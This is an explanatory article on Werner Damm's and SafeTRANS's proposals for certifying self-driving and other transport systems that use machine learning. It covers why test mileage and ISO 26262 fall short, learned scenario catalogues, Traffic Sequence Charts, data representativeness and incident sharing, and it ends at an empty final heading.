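# Werner Damm on certifying transport systems that use machine learning

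## Why do test driving and established safety standards fall short for vehicles that use machine learning?

Werner Damm is a German computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg who works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. Since at least 2016, he has also worked on what evidence regulators should require before allowing self-driving vehicles onto public roads when their software learned its task from data.

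Much of this work has been published through SafeTRANS, an Oldenburg-based association of manufacturers, suppliers, research institutes and universities that work on safety-critical embedded systems, meaning the computers inside cars, trains, aircraft and ships. Damm sat on its board in 2018 and was its chairman when it published a roadmap on AI in 2023. Few of the resulting texts are his alone, so the views in them generally belong to a group. He wrote or edited several with Peter Heidl or Roland Galbas, both of Bosch. *Controlling Risk for Highly Automated Transportation Systems Operating in Complex Open Environments* (Benedikt, Böde and colleagues, 2024), which discusses the risks of uncertain perception, has 58 co-authors, including Damm.

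*Type approval*, also called homologation, is the official permission to sell or operate a vehicle model. In Europe a manufacturer must first convince an independent body, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles. To show that a vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated setting, a manufacturer presents a *safety case*, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. That setting is the *operational design domain*, or ODD, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) gives the example of a motorway chauffeur whose ODD is a divided four-lane motorway in dry weather. A *learning-enabled component* is a part of the system whose behaviour came from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as the detector that finds pedestrians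 in a camera image.

In October 2018, some fifty German and American researchers and officials met in Washington to discuss automated driving. They agreed that industry could in principle already build highly automated vehicles. But according to the German Aerospace Center's *Societal and Technological Research Challenges for Highly Automated Road Transportation Systems*, which records the meeting, industry lacked a way to show that these vehicles were safe, and test driving alone was no longer enough to do so.

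### Counting miles

Damm and Galbas (2018) open *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation* by stating that a car's surroundings vary too much for field tests to cover enough kilometres for a statistically valid safety case. They treat this as settled and cite it without deriving it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the calculation behind it in 2016.

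Suppose a vehicle has a fixed probability $p$ of failing on any given mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of $p$ or worse, and who accepts a chance $\alpha$ of being fooled by luck, needs enough clean miles to push that number down to $\alpha$:

$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p}$$

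The approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $-\ln\alpha$ is about 3, so the tester needs roughly $3/p$ miles.

If a failure means a death, $p$ is $10^{-8}$, because about one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States. The tester then needs 300 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need nearly fourteen years. If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

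That testing shows only that the car is no worse than human drivers, and showing that it is better takes longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower, and let $H$ be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the same distance. That count varies by chance by about $\sqrt{H}$, so a shortfall of $0.2H$ is significant at the 95% level once it exceeds $1.645\sqrt{H}$. This requires an $H$ of about 68, or 6.8 billion miles of driving, and even then the test has only about an even chance of succeeding. SafeTRANS (2018) gave the same order of magnitude in its newsletter, billions of real test kilometres at every release cycle.

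Damm and Galbas speak of the "impossibility" of enough test driving. In *Recommendations on Actions and Research Challenges*, a 2016 position paper, Heidl and Damm also held that the complexity of the environment rules out enough field testing. The German version, *Forschungsherausforderungen und Handlungsempfehlungen*, uses the milder word "impraktikabel" (impractical), which seems more accurate. A rich company could drive 300 million miles, but it could not do so before approval at a bearable cost while keeping the car's software unchanged. Houssem Abdellatif of TÜV Süd, a German testing company, took much the same view at the Washington workshop, saying that type approval of such vehicles with traditional methods alone would be impossible or would take unreasonable effort.

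The formula also counts all miles equally, although some test a system much more than others. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told the workshop that critical events are rare and that a system may fail only when several of them coincide. Ten million miles on an empty, dry motorway would show little about how a system handles a child running out from behind a parked van in the rain. Easy miles therefore make the evidence weaker than the formula suggests, but testers who seek out hard situations could learn more per mile. The scenario catalogue that Damm and Galbas propose is based on this idea.

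John Rushby of the research institute SRI suggested another way to reduce the amount of test driving required. A manufacturer could start with a small number of vehicles and use their record to predict the failure rate of a larger fleet. Rushby claimed only that this might partly overcome the problem. It would also make the first members of the public who encounter the vehicles part of the test.

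### Miles gathered after deployment

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, and their fares cover the cost of much of the driving that Kalra and Paddock thought unaffordable.

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without causing a death, so such a record is weak evidence that a fleet kills fewer people. Milder crashes are far more common, so improvements can be detected over fewer miles. For a kind of crash that human drivers have once per million miles, detecting a 20% improvement takes about 68 million miles, a hundredth of the distance needed for deaths. Researchers can therefore find out whether a large fleet has fewer ordinary crashes long before they can find out whether it kills fewer people. Inferring the second from the first requires assuming that whatever makes the vehicle good at avoiding minor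 crashes also protects it in the strange situations where a learned detector fails badly. The human figures must also come from the same streets and hours and count the same crashes, since people often don't report small collisions.

Such miles also come too late for a European type approval, which is granted before deployment. According to the German Aerospace Center report, self-certification could bring faster innovation at the risk of crashes on deployment, while third-party approval avoids that risk but puts a heavier burden on manufacturers. The mileage problem therefore mostly affects regulators who want proof in advance. Miles that a fleet has already driven abroad might help them, but only to the extent that conditions there match the ODD in the application.

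Software updates are a further problem, because the $p$ in the formula applies to only one version of the software. Strictly speaking, an update resets the count to zero. In practice, engineers would keep some of the evidence. If the update doesn't affect the brakes, the evidence about the brakes still holds, and engineers can replay recorded drives through the new version to look for differences. This is harder with a retrained neural network, because retraining can change its response to any scene. Retraining it to stop missing cyclists at dusk, for example, may make it worse at something else. The old miles still count, but only with a separate argument that the new version is no worse than the old one.

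Damm and Galbas expected frequent updates. They wanted a "permanent safety procedure" to replace one-time approval. Vehicles would send data on near misses to an independent public body, and each safety-relevant change would go through a proven process. They did not work out how much of the old evidence would still be valid after a change.

### A detector without a fault

Besides test driving, manufacturers follow standards that govern how they develop a system. The central standard for car electronics is ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, to road vehicles. Engineers who follow it identify hazards, rate them on a scale of automotive safety integrity levels, and apply matching development and verification practices, with level D requiring the most rigorous.

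The definition of functional safety limits this approach. The introduction to a later standard, ISO 21448, repeats that definition as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the electrical and electronic system (ISO, 2022). Examples of such malfunctions are a broken wire, a flipped memory cell, or a programming error that sends the wrong torque to the steering motor. Engineers have good remedies for these faults, including redundant parts, monitors, and tests that compare the software with its written requirements.

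Suppose a pedestrian detector was trained on images of people walking upright, and a man crouches in the road to pick up his keys. The camera delivers a sharp image and the processor computes exactly the function that training produced, but the output is "no pedestrian" and the car drives on. No part has malfunctioned, yet the man is in as much danger as if the camera had failed. ISO 21448 covers this other source of hazards as insufficiencies of specification or performance.

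A more careful specification may not help. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify all functionality, but researchers cited in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) hold that nobody can fully specify perception except by defining a training set. It follows that nobody can fully verify it either, and testing remains incomplete in principle. The review suggests that the standard's workflow for developing a safety element before the rest of the vehicle is known might at least help organise work on a perception system.

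People in the industry reached a similar view independently of Damm. For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Markus Borg and colleagues reviewed the research on verifying machine learning and held a series of workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. They concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks, and that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to software units built with machine learning. This is expert judgement from one country in 2018, not a measurement of vehicle safety, but it came from people who had to work with the standard.

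### Safety targets that engineers cannot divide

Among the texts connected with Damm, the 2023 SafeTRANS roadmap explains the difficulty most fully. Damm moderated it and belonged to its academic team, while the industrial team came from companies including Bosch, Siemens, Volkswagen and ZF. The two teams had submitted an almost identical version to the German research ministry in December 2021 to support a planned research centre. The roadmap is a request for funding as well as an analysis of the problem, and it reports no experiments.

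Verifying a system means comparing it with an explicit statement of what it should do, such as "Never two trains on the same track segment!" In supervised learning, no such statement exists. The specification is implicit in the labels on the training data, perhaps a million pictures with boxes drawn around the pedestrians. These examples don't determine the right answer for a picture unlike any of them. A tester can write down "detect all pedestrians", but nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so a proof can't be based on that requirement.

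Components that use machine learning also fail in less predictable ways. A relay sticks open or closed, and its maker knows roughly how often. A learned detector may lose a person for one frame or for three seconds, place her a metre to the left, or switch between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and engineers often cannot tell in advance which conditions will cause which error. The roadmap's contributors want to understand these failure modes better and find ways to control them during training, for instance by making a failing component produce no output rather than erratic output.

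Without that knowledge, engineers can't reliably divide a safety target for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour, into requirements for the brakes, steering, sensors and other parts. This is a standard step in safety engineering, and it depends on knowing how each part fails and how the failures combine. To take an example with invented numbers, a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects the person. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail together once in a million encounters. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which is present in 1% of encounters, and each sensor then independently misses one person in ten. Each sensor's overall error rate is still one in 1,000, but both now fail together once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times more often than if all misses were independent.

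Engineers know common causes of this sort from conventional systems and look for them. With learned components they may not know what to look for, since the shared weakness could be a gap in the training data, which is less visible than fog. The roadmap calls extending this top-down division to machine learning an open issue. It says much the same about the opposite direction, in which engineers prove properties of single components and combine them into a guarantee for the whole system.

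### Damm on ISO 26262

Damm does not make the case against ISO 26262 in the two texts where one would expect it. He and Galbas do not discuss the standard in their 2018 paper, and he and Heidl do not mention it in the English position paper. In both texts, Damm and his coauthors argue from the complexity of traffic. The 2023 roadmap names the parent standard, IEC 61508, as an example of guidance made for systems without AI.

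Others around Damm discussed the standards more explicitly. At the Washington workshop, Daniel Watzenig of Graz University of Technology said that ISO 26262 covers errors and failures in components, while ISO 21448, then still a preliminary document, covers functional insufficiencies. In the 2018 SafeTRANS newsletter, Dirk Geyer of the engineering company AVL counted ISO 26262 among the standards that had given industry its normative basis, and named systems that adapt while running as part of the new challenge.

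Damm's own talk in Washington was about perception. He stressed the need to guarantee the "functional safety of the perception chain", because inaccurate sensing leads to a wrong picture of the situation, then to wrong predictions, and finally to wrong actions. Functional safety as defined in ISO 26262 does not cover inaccurate sensing without a malfunction, so he was using the term more broadly. Judging by his choice of words, he probably agrees with Watzenig.

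### What later standards have added

The roadmap's criticism that guidance was missing dates from 2021, and ISO has since published several relevant documents. ISO 21448 became a full standard in 2022. Engineers who follow it sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink the hazardous share, both known and unknown. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including the data sets behind a component and the safety argument for it. ISO/TS 5083 followed in 2025 and covers automated driving systems as a whole. These last two are a "publicly available specification" and a "technical specification", formats that ISO uses where a field is not yet ready for a full international standard. In *Interview with Moritz Schneider*, Hengl introduces Schneider, who represents BMW in standards work, as chair of the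 ISO group that is further developing the older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

The gap in what the standards cover has largely closed, and a manufacturer can no longer treat a detector that works as built but still overlooks people as outside their scope. The standards still leave a gap in method. Someone who applies ISO 21448 has to argue that undiscovered hazardous situations are rare enough, and has to choose and defend that threshold. Estimating the frequency of situations nobody has yet seen is the same statistical problem that made test driving so expensive. Similarly, ISO/PAS 8800 includes a step for setting safety requirements for a learned component, but no general method for deriving a tolerable error rate for a pedestrian detector from a target for the whole vehicle.

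## How did Damm and Galbas propose to learn a test catalogue from traffic data?

In May 2018, at a workshop in Gothenburg, Damm and Galbas proposed a method for finding the dangerous situations that a safety argument has to cover. Computers would learn these situations from recordings of real traffic and turn them into a *scenario catalogue*, a finite set of parametrised traffic situations, each with a requirement on how the vehicle must respond. Testers would put a vehicle through every scenario, mostly in simulation, which would replace much of the test driving. They call the proposal a "blueprint" and report no experiment.

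Damm and Galbas think such a catalogue is possible because people can learn to drive. They infer that traffic has a structure that a learner can pick up in reasonable time, and they assume that machine learning can find it too, given enough recordings and billions of simulated situations. A weakness of this inference is that a human learner has already spent about seventeen years watching how people, dogs and footballs move, and traffic recordings contain little of that experience.

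### Finding the hazards

The method starts from a *reference database* that combines recorded drives by test vehicles, footage from roadside cameras in test areas, and accident records. The recordings need labels close to the *ground truth*, meaning what was actually on the road. At first, Damm and Galbas assume that the vehicle perceives everything correctly and has full control of its movements, so the only remaining dangers come from traffic and road conditions.

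Damm and Galbas define a *hazard* as a condition in the data that is needed to explain a type of accident. A condition $p$ is necessary for accident type $A$ if no recorded situation without $p$ led to an accident of type $A$. The software starts with a list of known hazards, looks for accidents that the list can't explain, and learns a new or finer hazard from them. It repeats this until the list explains every type of accident in the database. The loop comes from formal verification, where engineers start with a coarse model of a system and add detail only where a proof attempt fails.

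In the paper's example, a car crashes into a tree on a bend. Suppose the only hazard on the list is "wet road surface". Many cars take wet bends safely, so wetness alone doesn't explain the crash. The software has to refine the hazard to water deep enough for aquaplaning, in which the tyres ride on a film of water and lose grip.

The example doesn't quite match the definition. A wet road is already necessary for an aquaplaning crash, though not sufficient. A necessary condition may also have nothing to do with the cause. If drivers switch on their headlights in heavy rain, every aquaplaning crash in the database may involve a car with its headlights on, and "headlights on" would then qualify as a hazard. More data would help little, because drivers everywhere use headlights in heavy rain. An engineer who knows about tyres could remove "headlights on" from the list, or a simulation could repeat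 the drive around the bend with the headlights off.

Damm and Galbas let the loop stop once the likelihood of having missed a contributing condition falls below a chosen level. That likelihood covers only accidents in the database, so its usefulness depends on how well the database represents real traffic.

### Simulating dangerous encounters

Recorded accidents are too few to test a vehicle thoroughly, so the method also needs simulated road users that behave like real ones. Damm and Galbas model them as *probabilistic hybrid automata*. Each automaton has a finite number of modes, with equations for the continuous motion within each mode and probabilities for the jumps between them. A cyclist approaching a junction might have modes for riding on, braking, waiting and turning left, with a small probability of turning left without a hand signal.

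The software would fit one automaton to each combination of road user and elementary situation, such as lorries joining a motorway. The fitted models would include rule-breaking at the rate found in the recordings, which differs between countries. Without it, simulation may leave a car unprepared for drivers who break the rules.

Next, the software generates scenarios that combine traffic situations, road users and hazards. In each one, the vehicle must reduce *criticality* to a tolerated level. Criticality is how close a situation is to an accident, weighted by how severe the accident would be. One simple indicator is the time left before a collision, which is two seconds if a 20-metre gap is closing at 10 metres per second. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) later reviewed such measures.

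To find out whether the catalogue is good enough, Damm and Galbas rely on *statistical model checking*, which means estimating from many simulated runs, with a stated error bound, how likely a system is to meet a formal requirement. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, a tester who wants an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, and accepts a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, needs at most

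$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs. For an accuracy of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 runs, however complicated the traffic is. Dangerous failures must be much rarer than one in a hundred, though. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure, by the same formula that applies to test miles.

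*Guided simulation* reduces this effort by steering the simulated road users towards dangerous behaviour. The tester then has to correct the results for this steering. If children run into the road a thousand times more often in the simulation than in reality, each simulation run in which this happens should count for only a thousandth as much. Damm and Galbas do not describe this correction, which requires knowing the real frequency.

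If the simulations show too much remaining risk, the software adds or refines scenarios and tries again. Damm and Galbas want to conclude that any vehicle that complies with the finished catalogue controls risk to the required level. But each simulation runs one particular vehicle, and they do not show that the conclusion holds for another manufacturer's car, which could pass the same tests and behave differently between the tested scenarios.

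### Adding errors back in

Real vehicles misperceive things and break down, so the next step drops the two assumptions. For each type of sensor, the software learns which environmental conditions make the sensor fail and how often those conditions occur. Low sun might blind a camera, for example. To get the data, engineers drive a test vehicle through an area with roadside sensors and compare its perception with the ground truth from those sensors. They also measure how often perception fails when none of the known bad conditions is present.

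The simulation then injects both kinds of error at the learned rates. It also injects hardware failures, whose rates Damm and Galbas assume manufacturers already know. If the vehicle sometimes hands control to a person, the simulation also needs a statistical model of how well drivers cope with a given level of risk.

Testing under perfect conditions first keeps the catalogue smaller, because testers don't have to combine every traffic hazard with every sensor fault from the start. But the injected errors must resemble real ones in their timing as well as their frequency. A single detector's misses can come in clusters, just as two sensors can fail together in fog. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in every frame of a given second is one in ten billion. A detector with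 the same average error rate that fails on people in dark coats may lose one of them for several seconds.

### Setting the tolerated risk

Damm and Galbas base the level of risk that society will tolerate on the second rule of the German transport ministry's ethics commission, which they take to mean that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as human drivers. The German text of the rule, in their appendix, is stricter because it allows approval only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

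Damm and Galbas take their figures for human performance from GIDAS, a German accident database, using accidents with injuries above level 1 (light injuries) on a medical severity scale. A vehicle must control each class of situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked vehicle or ice at a junction, as well as people do. This is stricter than requiring a better overall average, because a car could not make up for hitting more children by causing fewer rear-end collisions.

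However, an accident database mostly holds cases in which control failed. If it contains 40 crashes in which a child ran into the road, human drivers might have faced 50 such children or 50,000. Working out how well the drivers coped also requires the number of near misses, which would have to come from the ordinary traffic recordings.

The second step goes beyond human performance. Damm and Galbas pick out common classes of accident with injuries of level 3 or higher and tighten the requirements for those classes. They leave the degree of tightening to discussion with public authorities, who could consider what existing driver assistance, such as emergency braking in cities, already achieves. This step could reduce harm as the ethics commission asked.

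### Can finitely many scenarios be enough?

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a child can run into the road in infinitely many ways. The argument for a finite catalogue is that small changes in the starting conditions usually cause small changes in the outcome. A car at 50 km/h that starts braking at 8 m/s² half a second after the child appears needs about 19 metres to stop. At 51 km/h it needs roughly 60 centimetres more. One scenario with a suitable margin can therefore represent a range of speeds.

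Outcomes change abruptly only when the mode changes, for example when the tyres lose their grip or the child turns back. Damm and Galbas argue that only finitely many mode changes happen in a limited time and that the motion within each mode falls into finitely many classes, so the set of scenarios is finite. They cite proofs of similar results for simpler systems, which hold if the system is robust enough that tiny disturbances don't change whether it is safe.

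The proposal depends on finding every mode change that affects criticality. A safety margin around known behaviour doesn't help if the database contains no example of a person stepping back into the road to pick up a dropped phone. Damm and Galbas concede that the analysis "hinges greatly" on learning good models and that pedestrian models need much more research. They also say that describing traffic requires an unbounded number of automata running in parallel, so somebody first has to limit how many road users the analysis considers at once.

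Even then, a small change in the surroundings can cause an abrupt change in the vehicle's behaviour. A slightly different image can change a neural network's output, and a planner may switch from braking to swerving, so passing a test at 50 km/h doesn't prove that the car would pass at 51. A finite catalogue may also be enormous. Thirty hazards that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations, and Damm and Galbas want the vehicle to control risk in all of them. Their argument makes a finite list of requirements plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone could test a vehicle against the whole list.

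### Why the catalogue needs a formal language

Ordinary language is too vague for such a catalogue, because one laboratory might take "close behind" to mean ten metres and another twenty. Damm and Galbas also want software to check whether a recorded situation falls under an existing scenario. Without that check, nobody could tell whether the catalogue is complete or which gap an accident had exposed. They therefore chose Traffic Sequence Charts, a visual language with formal semantics that Damm, Kemper and colleagues (2018) proposed for specification and acceptance testing.

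A chart looks rather like a comic strip. Each panel, or *spatial view*, shows symbols for cars, lanes and obstacles, and describes a state that must hold for some period. The symbols' positions have exact meanings. In an example from *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026), a green car to the left of a white one means that the green car's largest x-coordinate is smaller than the white car's smallest.

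*A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (Becker, 2025), a dissertation that Damm reviewed, includes a chart for overtaking on a road with two lanes. The car moves to the left lane, accelerates until it is at least 20 km/h faster than the vehicle ahead, passes it, and returns to the right lane once it is at least 50 metres in front. On its own, this sequence is an *existential* chart, which describes a possible course of events. One matching drive satisfies it, however the car behaves the rest of the time.

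To turn the example into a requirement, an engineer puts a *pre-chart* in front of it. The left half describes the past, in which the car is in the right lane, less than 50 metres behind a slower vehicle. The right half describes the future, in which the other vehicle stays in its lane and doesn't accelerate. The car must complete the manoeuvre within 40 seconds *whenever* both halves hold.

Software can turn such a chart into a test monitor, a program that checks a drive as it happens. One part of the monitor computes distances, speeds and lanes and lists the panels that currently hold. Another part checks their order and runs the clock. For the overtaking rule, the clock would start when the car comes within 50 metres of the slower vehicle. If that vehicle speeds up after 30 seconds, the rule did not apply. If the slower vehicle stays in its lane for 40 seconds without accelerating and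 the car is still behind it, the car has broken the rule.

Grundt, Köhne and colleagues (2022) described this two-part design in *Towards Runtime Monitoring of Complex System Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions* and tried it on a simpler chart, in which a car passes a stationary obstacle in less than 45 seconds. Their monitor gives a verdict as soon as no later event could change it, and it worked in trial runs in the driving simulator CARLA. However, that chart was only a sequence of panels, and they had not yet worked out monitors for charts with an "if … then" structure, which requirements like the overtaking rule need. In *Runtime Monitoring of Complex Scenario-based Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions*, Stemmer, Saxena and colleagues (2025) showed how to build monitors for realistic requirements. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), where this work took place, describes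 the technology in *Scenario-based Monitoring* as an experimental proof of concept.

A large catalogue can also contain contradictions. For example, if one rule forbids driving faster than 130 km/h and the vehicle ahead is doing 120, the overtaking rule requires 140, and the car can't obey both. Becker wrote software that looks for such conflicts and tried it on German overtaking rules and part of a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. Full consistency is probably undecidable, meaning no program could settle it in every case, so he checks weaker conditions. If one of them fails, the rules conflict, but rules that pass may still conflict.

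Industry was already working on its own language, OpenSCENARIO. Damm and Galbas objected in 2018 that it could only give examples of desired behaviour, not express requirements on all behaviour. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) trace its development from single, fully specified scenarios to scenarios with parameter ranges, and then to a separate language in 2022 with its own temporal logic. This language lets an engineer state conditions on a scenario without specifying each action.

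Their analysis supports Damm and Galbas's view that descriptions need to be concise. They prove that a formula of constant size can cover $2^n$ scenarios of $n$ steps, while a description by parameters may have to grow in proportion to $2^n$. But generating a test drive from conditions requires solving them, whereas a computer can draw thousands of examples from parameter ranges in seconds. The standard has moved towards what Damm and Galbas wanted, although industry did not adopt their charts.

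### What later projects built

Damm and Galbas announced two companion papers, one to formally justify the hazard learning and one to justify testing under perfect conditions before adding errors. It is unclear whether either appeared. The nearest later work is *A Scenario Discovery Process Based on Traffic Sequence Charts* (Damm, Möhlmann and Rakow, 2019), which Becker describes as a process for discovering scenarios that expose the violation of a safety goal. This is a related but different task. Without the proofs, the "formal confidence levels" in the 2018 abstract remain an aim.

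PEGASUS, a German industry project that was already running in 2018, used a catalogue of basic motorway scenarios. Its developers worked these out from where another road user starts and where it could hit the car, rather than learning them from accidents. This is feasible on a motorway, where traffic moves in one direction and there are no pedestrians, but much harder in a city.

The follow-up project, VVM, addressed city traffic. According to Galbas (2020), it had 23 partners and a budget of €47 million for the four years from July 2019. Its *criticality analysis* is the closest successor to the hazard learning of 2018. The main paper on it is *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, by Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, including Galbas. Researchers use expert knowledge and data to identify conditions that might make traffic dangerous, then examine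 whether each condition plausibly causes the danger or merely accompanies it. In the aquaplaning example, this step could rule out the headlights.

At the project's final event, Neurohr (2023) reported that the researchers had formalised such conditions, modelled their causes and effects, and measured how strongly they were associated with danger. This carried out part of Damm and Galbas's plan, but with much more human judgement than they had intended. It did not settle whether a finite catalogue can be complete. Neurohr's (2021) slides on the method list the assumptions that the number of relevant conditions is limited and manageable, and that they all leave traces in the growing database.

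## What evidence about the environment would a certificate need?

An authority that receives a scenario catalogue with an application for type approval has to judge whether the data used to build the catalogue represent the roads where the vehicle will drive. Damm and Galbas define completeness formally, but their definition concerns only the data, not how well the data represent those roads.

### Complete relative to the database

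Damm and Galbas call the learned set of hazards "DB complete" with confidence level $cl$ once the chance of having missed a contributing condition falls below the chosen level $cl$. They apply the same idea to the conditions that make a sensor fail and to the finished catalogue. For the catalogue, $cl$ limits the remaining chance that a vehicle fails to keep risk within the tolerated level.

The name "confidence level" is misleading. In statistics a higher confidence level means stronger evidence, but $cl$ is an upper bound on the chance of an error, so smaller is better. A regulator who demanded a level of 0.95 in the usual sense could accept a process with up to a 95% chance of having missed something.

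Damm and Galbas also leave open where the chance of missing a condition comes from. A database is fixed, so a given condition either appears in it or doesn't. The chance could come from the learning algorithm, or from which stretches of traffic somebody happened to record. A regulator would learn something about the road only in the second case.

Even a perfect search of the database can find only the factors that somebody recorded. If the database has no entry for tyre tread, the software can't learn that worn tyres explain some of the crashes on wet bends. Damm and Galbas start from the object types that the OpenSCENARIO initiative lists. In effect, they assume that nothing else matters, although they expect the learning process to extend the list.

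The main limit, which they acknowledge, is that the catalogue will not suffice for approval in areas where the hazards or the behaviour of road users differ significantly from those in the database. Their guarantee holds only as long as real traffic matches the recorded distributions.

### A hazard that becomes more common

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this condition matters. Suppose a car fails in one in a million situations on a clear road and in one in a hundred on ice. If $h$ is the share of situations with ice, the overall probability of failure is

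$$P = (1-h)\cdot 10^{-6} + h\cdot 10^{-2}$$

In the database, ice is present in 0.1% of situations, which gives a probability of about $1.1\times10^{-5}$. The manufacturer then sells the same car in a region where the share is 5%, and the probability rises about 45 times, to $5.0\times10^{-4}$. More data from the first region would not help, because even a billion situations recorded there would give an estimate that is accurate to within about 2% for that region but too low by a factor of about 45 for the second.

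Engineers can recalculate the overall failure rate for the new region only if they know that ice is a hazard. They can then look up how often roads freeze there, but they also need a separate failure rate for ice. To see even ten failures on ice, they would need about a thousand icy situations, or about a million recorded situations in all.

SafeTRANS wants training data that match real distributions and also cover rare edge cases. These goals conflict because a database that matches real traffic contains few rare events, and adding more makes them look more common than they are. Engineers can reconcile the two with the same correction that guided simulation needs.

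### Six questions about the data

The 2023 roadmap from SafeTRANS lists six research questions about such a database. It uses the word "artefact" for anything in the surroundings that a system may have to take into account. In plainer words, the questions are:

1. Which of the recorded artefacts matter for a given function, such as changing lanes?
2. Does the database contain all the artefacts that matter?
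3. If not, how can engineers find or generate the missing ones?
4. Can a small change in an object's physical properties make it relevant, or stop it from being relevant?
5. Does the function work correctly in every recorded situation that lies within the ODD?
6. Do the relevant artefacts include everything the vehicle needs to notice that it has left its ODD, and do all the situations it can't handle lie outside?

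The contributors illustrate the first question with a database that labels people only as "pedestrian". A driver assistance system trained on it might predict that every pedestrian will watch the traffic before stepping into the street, but a child will run after a lost ball without looking. The database could label children separately, but the contributors also warn that finer classes increase the risk of confusing them. A detector with separate classes for children and adults will sometimes mistake a tall child for an adult. The car could instead treat everybody as a possible child, but then it would drive very slowly past every bus stop.

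The fourth question matters because sensors are imprecise and slow, so a vehicle can't rely on distinctions finer than its sensors can measure. For the ODD, the contributors give the example of a roundabout function meant for countries where drivers mostly keep to their lanes. In a city like Rome, the system would have to detect the unusual traffic and switch itself off.

Any answers would also go out of date. For example, city traffic recorded in 2000 contains no e-scooters, so it was no longer representative by 2020. According to the roadmap, a safety case becomes invalid when the environment changes in a way that affects safety, and a security update or further learning can also require a new assessment. The contributors want methods for keeping the case up to date, including having systems recertify themselves online after a relevant change. All of this is a research programme, and they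 report no answers.

### Narrow and wide domains

Some systems avoid most of these questions. Line 1 of the Paris Metro runs without drivers, and the way the railway and its stations are built keeps people and other trains off the track, so nobody has to model how a child runs after a ball. The evidence about the environment is mostly about barriers, which an engineer can inspect.

As SafeTRANS points out, guaranteeing such a narrow domain is expensive, and most methods for validating systems in narrow domains do not scale to wide ones. In city traffic, engineers often can't write down the boundary of the operational design domain as rules, so the system has to learn it from data. The check meant to catch unfamiliar situations then also depends on learning from data, so it has the same weakness as the detector it protects.

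A main-line train can't leave its track, but people and obstacles can get onto the track. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain that European rules let a developer justify a level of risk by pointing to a similar system already in use. Driverless metros can't serve as the reference for main-line trains because they run in a protected environment.

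Human train drivers are the other obvious benchmark, but there is no settled figure for how well they perform. Simple approaches assume one error per thousand hours, which would set a strict target. Lahneche and colleagues (2024), whom Thomas and Conrad cite, found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. The German project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, which for a detector means missing at most one obstacle in a hundred.

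A target of 1% is far easier to verify statistically. By the formula for test miles, about 300 independent encounters without a miss would rule out a higher failure rate at 95% confidence. Choosing 300 encounters that resemble what trains will meet is difficult. Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", an idea from Schleiss and colleagues (2022), and checking that the training data represent each one and that the detector works in it. If each of a thousand micro-ODDs needed its own 300 encounters, the total would be 300,000, and developers would have to stage or simulate most of them.

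This division would help with the ice problem, because engineers could combine the failure rate for each condition with how often that condition occurs in a new region. But they can only divide the ODD by conditions they have thought of. In ordinary software, engineers look for forgotten cases by measuring how much of the code their tests execute. That check is useless for a neural network, since a single random input can run most of the code.

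### Learning from incidents

Damm proposes to fill gaps in the data by continuing to learn from vehicles in the field after approval. In 2016 Heidl and Damm recommended that manufacturers commit to supplying field data anonymously to a publicly accredited "trust center". An independent authority would assess the data, and the results would go into the tests that later vehicles must pass.

Damm and Galbas call this "community learning", because the vehicles pool their experience instead of each learning for itself. Suppose one company's car nearly hits somebody on an e-scooter. Analysts check whether any scenario in the catalogue covers the encounter, and if none does, they add one. Every manufacturer then has to show that its cars, including those already on the road, can handle the new scenario. Any cars on the road that can't handle it receive an update. Approval becomes continuous, and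 other manufacturers can fix the problem before their own cars make the same mistake.

Participants in the 2018 Washington workshop, which the German Aerospace Center co-organised, wanted the traffic database and the catalogue to be openly available and maintained by an independent group. The 2023 roadmap compares the exchange of incident data to the one in civil aviation, which a public authority has supervised for many years.

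Manufacturers have reasons to withhold the data, since it would expose their weaknesses to regulators and competitors. Anonymity makes sharing easier but analysis harder, because analysts need to know which sensors and software version were involved. Damm and Galbas expect liability to encourage sharing. A manufacturer acting alone would carry the whole liability for every update, so they think a common safety process would work better.

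### What regulators require in 2026

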